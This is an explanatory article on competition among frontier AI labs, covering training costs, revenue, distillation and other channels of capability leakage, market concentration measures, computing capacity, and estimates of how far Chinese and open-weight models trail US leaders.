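# Competition among frontier AI labs and the effect of copying on their incentives for safety and secrecy

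## What frontier labs sell and how rivals can copy it

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies do this, mainly because the computing power costs so much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Followers are developers whose best models are behind the leading one but catching up. The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after a leader has reached it. Followers shorten the lag partly through their own research and partly by learning from the leaders, in some cases by training on text that the leaders' models write for customers. The lag affects how much a leader can earn from a model, and therefore how much it can spend on research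 and safety. It also affects how much of its work the leader is willing to show.

### Making a frontier model and paying for it

Most of these models are language models. A language model consists of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short piece of code. Given any stretch of text, the code uses the weights to compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training is the process of adjusting the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and, after each prediction, shifts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The pretrained model has broad knowledge and can continue text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

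Later stages of training shape how the model behaves. The developer first shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test or a second model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way often write out their reasoning step by step before the answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. Good tasks and reliable graders are expensive to build, but a rival can obtain substitutes for both from a finished model.

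Final training runs for released models account for a small part of what labs spend on computing for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to those runs. The rest paid for work such as trial runs, artificial training data and basic research. Final runs took roughly 23% of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their finances to list in Hong Kong.

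A follower that already knows which ideas work can skip many of the leader's experiments. If followers do, they should put a larger share of their computing budget into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it, and MiniMax's share for final runs falls to as little as 12% when Denain and Wu leave out its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the matter, but followers clearly have an opportunity to save, because most of the leader's spending went on finding out what to do.

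Nearly all of this money is spent before the first sale. The developer then pays to run the model for customers, which also takes a lot of computing, but this cost rises with use, as does revenue. Epoch AI, working from press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimated the company's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, its computing costs for serving customers at $2.7 billion and its computing costs for research and training at $4.1 billion. That left $1.8 billion after serving costs and before salaries, less than half the cost of computing for research and training.

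A lab earns the money back by selling access to its models, mainly through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes three ways to buy access to Anthropic's Claude models: the API, which charges per token and brings in the most revenue; contracts that reserve capacity for large firms; and personal subscriptions at $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. In each case, customers receive the model's text output but not its weights.

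By 2026 this business had grown large. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, so it came fairly close to covering its running costs. Its commitments have also grown, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing obligations at roughly $800 billion.

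Each model has only a short time to earn revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar's reading of the company's share-sale filing in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026). Some of that reflects customers moving to Anthropic's own newer models, so the figure does not measure how much revenue rivals take. But a rival that catches up within six months is competing with models that still bring in most of the leader's sales. Business customers can also switch to cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called that risk "existential" and said some open models were as good.

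### Channels of leakage

Capability leakage occurs when rivals acquire a lab's capabilities without its consent and without paying it. This happens through several channels, and what rivals get varies considerably between them.

Rivals can learn from published papers how to arrange a training run or score a task, but they still have to find the chips, data and engineers. Rumours spread the same kind of information in less detail. Denain and Wu add a form of leakage that no lab can prevent if it wants customers. Releasing a product proves that something is possible, and competitors can then concentrate on it.

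The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. A rival can train the model further or use it to generate training data, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account. The rival doesn't automatically get the original training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments. Developers that publish weights accept that rivals can use them this way, often because they want wider use and outside scrutiny. According to an open letter that the software developer Willison discusses on his weblog, open weights let a broad community find a model's vulnerabilities and develop safeguards for it.

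Departing staff take know-how with them, including knowledge of failed approaches, which labs seldom publish. Labs use much of their computing power for exploration, so one experienced researcher may save a new employer a good deal of it. Confidentiality agreements protect documents and specific secrets better than they protect judgement. California, where several leading US labs have their headquarters, generally does not enforce clauses that bar people from joining a competitor.

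A thief who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do at that point. The thief needs chips to run the model but not to train it, and falls behind again when the next version appears. Stolen code reveals methods, which stay useful for longer. Weights can also leak without a break-in. A mailing-list post, *Phrase Of The Week*, quotes an Ars Technica account of how the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, shortly before Stanford University researchers built a model called Alpaca on them. That small project also copied in a second way, by using answers from an OpenAI model as training data.

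Copying through a model's outputs is the hardest kind to prevent because the outputs are also the product. Anyone with an account can buy them at the list price and, with enough of them, learn how the model handles a whole class of problems.

### How distillation works

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a student that is good at analysing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives this instruction as typical: "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". The developer sends the teacher an instruction like this, followed by a table of monthly sales and the question of whether the fall in March was more than chance. The teacher answers that sales fell 18% in March, that they usually move by about 4% from month to month, and that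 chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The developer saves the prompt and the full answer, including its working, as one training record. During training, the student reads the prompt and predicts the saved answer token by token, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make each of those tokens more probable. After training on many thousands of such records, covering different tables and questions, the student tends to work through new tables in the same way.

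In traditional distillation, the student learned from the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Suppose the teacher gives "unlikely" a probability of 0.7 and "doubtful" 0.2 at some point in an answer. A student given those numbers learns both, while a student given only the text learns that the teacher wrote "unlikely" this time. A student copying from text alone therefore needs more examples to learn the same thing, but it requires only ordinary access to the teacher.

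Reasoning traces make up some of the difference. In eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, the security researcher Florian Tramèr compares them to a mathematics book that works through every step, which teaches far more than a list of final answers. The teacher model can also supply the expensive parts of the later training stages. Anthropic has reported rivals using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and says that distillers also use such models to generate the tasks.

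A distillation project can be quite small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model, and could reuse the answers without paying OpenAI again. The investigation also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that a developer still needs its own advanced computing power.

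### Permitted copying, broken terms and theft

Distillation itself is not illegal, and much of it is routine. Frontier labs distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and these make up part of what they sell. Distilling a competitor's model is also common. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that xAI had done some of it with OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

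OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation that violates their terms of service, which restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. A developer that does this breaches a contract. According to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), whether it also breaks any other law depends on how it got access to the teacher model and on which contracts and statutes govern that access. Copyright gives the labs little protection. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) finds infringement unlikely under existing US law, and Sokhansanj points out that the code copyright might protect never passes through the API, while machine-written text has no human author. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* accordingly treats contract law as the main area of dispute. But a contract claim is of limited use against a foreign company that opened its accounts under false names.

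The false names may matter more legally than the copying. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. But Sokhansanj argues that using fake identities or misrepresented credentials to get around a ban could be enough.

Theft in the ordinary sense means taking what the lab keeps secret. According to Guan's 2025 presentation on US law, trade secret law protects weights, code and private data but presumes that studying a product through its public interface is lawful. Guan adds that the line between permissible probing and "improper means" remains blurred. Extracting a model's reasoning traces is close to that line. Sokhansanj accepts that a trade secret claim would look different if distillers could obtain a model's full non-public reasoning, but sees no evidence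 that they do. Anthropic says that one rival tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, but this is not evidence that the rival succeeded.

*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) observes that in September 2026 the US Justice Department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, and that in the same month US authorities condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. These positions conflict if learning from someone else's text is itself wrong, but they are easier to reconcile if the wrong is gaining access by fraud, which Sokhansanj thinks policy should focus on.

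### The puzzle

High fixed costs normally push an industry towards few firms. A company that has paid for its model can spread the cost over every additional customer, while a newcomer must find the same sum before it has any customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone had committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Based on these costs, one would expect a handful of labs to have large and lasting leads.

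Cheap copying reduces what a lab can earn from its lead. Economists call the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps its appropriability. If a model is worth *V* in total and the lab keeps a share *a*, the lab recovers a fixed cost *F* only when *a* × *V* is at least *F*. Each generation of models has raised *F*, and copying lowers *a*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a sponsor of a bipartisan bill in the US Congress complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

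The labs themselves built their models on published research, open-source software and other people's writing, and Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation helps keep a few companies from controlling AI. Cheaper copies may also bring in users who would never have paid the leader's price, so that *V* grows while *a* shrinks. High costs can limit exploration to very few firms, and easy copying can still leave each of them only a brief period to profit from it.

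It is an open question how much a lab in that position will invest in safety, meaning the money, computing power and staff it uses, and the release delays it accepts, to make a model less likely to cause harm. A short lead leaves less profit to fund this work and less time to hold a model back for testing, but the lab also has less reason to rush if being first is worth less. The leader's safety investment may not protect anyone from copies of its model. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest here, says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. Sokhansanj wants a government institute to test that claim before Congress legislates on it.

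A lab that fears copying can hide its models' reasoning traces, vet its customers, publish less, or keep its best model off the market and use it only in-house. Keeping the model in-house stops rivals from copying it through its outputs, but the lab gives up the sales that were meant to pay for it. All of these measures also leave outside researchers, including those who look for dangerous behaviour, with less to examine.

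## How concentrated frontier development is

There are few frontier labs, as expected given the high fixed costs. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, now have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year from selling models. It is harder to tell whether the number of labs is shrinking, because revenue, computing power and model quality have followed different trends.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared market share. Squaring gives large firms more weight. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

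### Revenue and usage

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies about the language models they used in their products and operations. By mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of this use, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, between about 2,130 and 2,300. The lower figure assumes that the remaining 13% was split among many tiny developers, and the higher figure assumes that one developer had all of it. Five equal firms would score 2,000, and four would score 2,500.

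At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 50% of the same market, which contributes 2,500 points before counting other companies' shares. By this measure, the market became less concentrated over those two years.

A survey by the venture capital firm a16z gives a higher figure. It found that OpenAI still received about 56% of what large companies spent on models, which alone puts the index above 3,100. Some of the gap arises because Menlo Ventures measured use, while a16z measured spending. Both firms invest in the industry. The a16z survey also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which roughly 85% used OpenAI's products and 55% used Anthropic's. Because many companies buy from both, these figures add up to more than 100% and can't go into the index, but they show that customers need not commit to one supplier.

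Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). In the third quarter, it took in about $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic therefore had 63% of the pair's combined revenue. Google, Meta and SpaceX sell models as part of much larger businesses, so outsiders can't calculate the full index. But Anthropic and OpenAI alone keep it above 1,800 unless all other labs together earned more than about $19.5 billion in the quarter, which is more than Anthropic earned.

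Differences in accounting make Anthropic's share look larger. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its portion of some such sales, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). Before 2026 that portion was 20%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. On a $100 sale of this kind, Anthropic would have booked $100 and OpenAI $20.

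Neither company is clearly gaining share on the other. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, and 凤凰网 puts OpenAI's at about $6.7 billion, so Anthropic's share of their combined revenue was also 63% that quarter. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to around 47%, which is about the same as OpenAI's. The index also would not show a change of leader if the two firms swapped shares, because the sum of squares would stay the same.

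### Computing capacity and capital spending

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the five frontier labs used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
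| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

Five equal labs would score 2,000, so these five were fairly evenly matched. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the lab, its other products and its cloud customers. The estimates also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

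The table treats the five labs as the whole market, although Epoch AI finds that frontier labs probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power. A newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest, but it would have to deal with a small group of owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, but the labs that use it remain fairly evenly matched.

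The same few companies do most of the building. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects $770 billion for the year. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. None of the four accounts for more than about 30% of their combined total.

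Labs without their own data centres sign long contracts for computing. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by the time it amended its share-sale filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which also puts Anthropic's revenue in late November at a rate of $81 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic has committed about eleven years' revenue. The payments are spread over a long period, but Williams concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. Anthropic's suppliers under these contracts include two of its rivals, Google and SpaceXAI.

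### US and Chinese capacity

Chinese developers have much less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate that the computers could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings. From Huawei's sales over time, they estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation there.

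A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the capacity of an H100, so the Horinger site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing single sites could mislead if China spread its chips over many smaller ones. But Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to the same analysis. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they amount to about 690,000, well under half of what OpenAI alone was using three months earlier. This total leaves out Huawei's older chips, other Chinese makers' chips, Nvidia chips in China and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government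 can't see how China uses its computing power without requiring something like identity checks on customers.

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable supply will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures implies that Nvidia would still produce about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei. Chinese developers nevertheless stay within months of the best models, so keeping up must depend on more than computing power.

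### Labs near the best model, mergers and entry

The number of leading labs depends on how far a lab can trail the best model and still count as leading. In late November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Parekh, who calls the frontier "a two-horse race". Parekh's scoreboard compares only those two labs, so it does not show how close Google is. Epoch AI's June brief reports an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A limit a little above 8 points would therefore have included the best open-model developer for much of the first half of the year.

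The number of labs has not obviously fallen since 2024. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power cover the same five labs in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI chose the five with hindsight, so it would have missed any that dropped out early. One of the five, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked the combined company behind Anthropic and warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", because Google was planning to raise $80 billion to expand.

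When two rivals with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which equals 2*ab*. A merger of Anthropic and SpaceXAI would add about 390 points to the computing index in the table. The US guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market already above 1,800. SpaceX's deal with xAI added nothing to the index because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own.

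SpaceX's purchase of the programming tool Cursor also doesn't show up in measured market share. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Cursor had offered programmers models from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the deal gave one lab control of a channel its rivals used to reach customers. Such control can give a lab influence over its competitors.

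Meta re-entered the competition with a new family of models called Muse, releasing Muse Wonder in October 2026 and Muse Ember in November. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan 2026) describes Muse Ember as a model for managing AI agents. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta was using nearly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than SpaceXAI, so ample computing power evidently does not guarantee a leading model.

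### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Frontier AI has the main feature of such an industry, high fixed costs that each additional lab must pay again. Roughly, if customers together pay labs Π a year above the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each lab *F* a year, at most Π/*F* labs can cover their costs.

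The number of labs falls only if *F* grows faster than Π, and recently both have grown fast. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget. Over roughly the same period, company spending on AI more than quadrupled to $177 billion, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The comparison is loose because labs receive only part of that money, but it helps explain why rising costs have not yet driven labs out. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by customers of the payments company Ramp rose only 1.65% in October, which would compound to about 22% in a year. If the whole market slowed to that rate while training costs kept tripling, the revenue would support fewer labs.

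Chips could also become a bottleneck. Today the leading labs can increase their computing capacity faster than the world total grows by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may use a much larger share of the total, and each lab's growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. A lab that had signed contracts early could then keep its rivals short of capacity.

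User data is a weaker reason to expect few firms. A lab with many users can see which tasks people bring and where its model fails, and can train on what it learns. OpenAI has around a billion users and should have gained the most from this, yet its share of use by companies fell by half in under two years. Rivals can also get some of this benefit by training on a leader's outputs.

The most far-reaching argument is that AI will speed up AI research, so that the leader improves faster and its lead compounds. If capability doubles every *D* months and a follower trails by *L* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lag, that ratio is about 1.26 if capability doubles every year and 16 if it doubles every month. Faster progress could therefore turn a short lag into a very large advantage, even if the lag stayed at four months.

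Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that progress will accelerate in this way. They point out that each further gain in a model's performance has required multiplying the computing power used, and that hardware and electricity would limit even an AI that could improve itself. They also argue that followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This assumes that followers have time to reach that point, which becomes less plausible as growth speeds up. Their argument about hardware is stronger, although hardware limits would favour whichever labs already have the most chips.

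### Switching and price competition

Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI does not lend itself to natural monopoly, as do Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom they cite. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, which protects the largest one, but a language model is about as useful to a company whether or not its competitors use it. Customers who treat models as interchangeable can switch to whichever is cheapest or best that month, and the labs' positions on the leaderboards have changed often. Open weights add to the competition, because any cloud company can run a published model and charge little more than the cost of the computing.

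Switching is harder for some customers than this suggests. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) says that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which large companies have built into the systems that test and release their software. PitchBook credits it with 54% of company spending on AI coding. Distrust can also discourage switching. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Osmonbekov's *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026), says that US companies in particular do not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models. However, Anthropic won its own business customers from OpenAI, which had half the market in 2023, so switching costs did not protect OpenAI for long.

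Prices have fallen most sharply below the frontier. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Ember at 36, eight points below Muse Wonder, and found that it cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Customers who need only that level of performance have little reason to pay for more. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their best models, according to Parekh. They may be competing closely, or neither may want to start a price war over its best product. List prices also leave out discounts.

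OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter partly through what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". The company also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Most of that loss may come from research on future models rather than from serving customers. Even so, prices this low last only as long as investors are willing to cover the losses, and labs with poorer backers may not survive a long price war. Low AI prices in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that many labs will still be competing in 2030.

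### Market share and technical lead

Anthropic had 63% of the two leaders' combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but two months later its best public model was level with OpenAI's. Revenue depends on contracts, sales staff, reputation and available computing power as well as on the model, and it changes slowly when a rival catches up. A company can dominate sales with a technical lead of a few weeks or none, and a lab well ahead in research may sell very little. Shares of revenue or chips therefore don't measure the lag between labs, which has to be estimated by comparing the models themselves.

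Public scores leave out the models that labs keep to themselves. OpenAI measures how well its models predict text, with lower scores being better. Parekh reads OpenAI's chart as showing about 0.76 for the company's best public model and about 0.73 for an unreleased one. That gap is more than half the size of the gap between GPT-4, at about 0.91, and GPT-5.3-Codex, at about 0.87. Each lab measures this on its own data, so these figures can't be used to tell whether OpenAI's unreleased model is ahead of Anthropic's.

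The index also treats every firm as an independent competitor, even when one relies on another. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, which could in principle put pressure on it by raising the price. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs counts as a full competitor, although its next model may depend on continued access to the leader's models.

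## How far followers trail the leaders

A follower's lag is the time between its model's release and the earlier release of the first leading model to reach the score that the follower's model had at release. People disagree about the lag mostly because they choose different scores, and partly because they choose different dates.

### From scores to days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far the main open-weight models released since May 2024 lagged behind proprietary models. The calculation used scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The first proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag at release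 was 64 days.

The same method gives a lag of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The followers also include US companies. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, about three months further behind than the best Chinese model.

The release date can be ambiguous. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it was due to publish the weights. Counting from the unveiling cuts the lag to 52 days. Franzen also reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. The lag measures how far a follower is behind whichever lab is ahead, so a follower that trails that lab may already have passed another leader.

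By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a change in its score. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, then drops. If a follower released a model every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at release, its lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. Estimates made on launch day therefore measure the lag at its lowest. The lag also keeps growing if the leaders stop improving, even though the gap in capability stays the same.

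### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) pools more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. In the usual form of such models, the expected score is

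1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model five points more capable should score about 73%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts.

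Epoch AI measured how far China trails the US by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting the time since the best US model last scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

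The gap in points shrank and then widened again. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP, puts it at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. The best US models gained about 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 1.5 a month. At that rate, a gap of 3 points is roughly two months of progress, and a gap of 9 points is roughly six.

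Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with US ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.

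The four-month average lag depends on a generous test for when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted a follower as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the follower's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

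An estimate from November 2026 also puts the lag at six months. Replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, the LessWrong user StanislavKrym noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had an ECI of 162 and that the first model to exceed this was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, exactly six months before Moonshot unveiled its model. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored only 159 in Epoch AI's May data. Scores change when Epoch AI refits the index, so comparisons are reliable only within a single edition.

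By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with Anthropic's top model leading by just 2.7% in March 2026. But a small percentage lead can represent months of work. The leaders took four to six months to gain 8 points on the ECI, only about 5% of the leading model's score.

### Where nine months comes from

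Several estimates of the gap go as high as nine months, but they have different bases. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the US labs' lead at six to nine months as a premise for a broader argument about the two countries. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may reach nine months under pressure from export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

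*US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, estimates from a spring 2026 chart that Chinese models trail US models by six to nine months. The chart put the best US model about 450 Elo points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which under the usual formula means it should win about 93% of comparisons between the two. Ratings rose at similar rates in both countries, but China's line started later. This is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's because it rests on one person's reading of a chart.

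An estimated lag of near nine months can also come from measuring late in a follower's release cycle. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 on the ECI, more than eight months after o3's release in April.

Some estimates predict how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level, rather than measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends of two Chinese labs to the estimated level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. Counted from April, the forecasts were 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai. Extending the trend for the whole Chinese frontier gave 11 months.

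The forecasts may overestimate the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 in October, just below the 163 that SCSP gives for Claude Fable 5, a released model about as capable as Mythos Preview. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two scores may come from different editions of the index.

### Errors and their direction

Two Moonshot models show how much the choice of benchmarks matters.

| Model | Scores used | Counted from | Lag in months |
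|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | Announcement | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Weights | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (scaling01) | Announcement | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Weights | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ECI (reply to Abu Baker) | Announcement | 6.0 |

The table gives ranges because a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 (then 49 days old) and Claude Fable 5 (then 37 days old). Raschka's rule always uses the better of the two models, which is normally the newer one, so it gives the shorter lag. Another method fits a smooth trend to each country's models and measures the time between the lines. It gave a lag of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months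 on the ECI, but it would overstate the lag if Kimi K3 marked a real jump.

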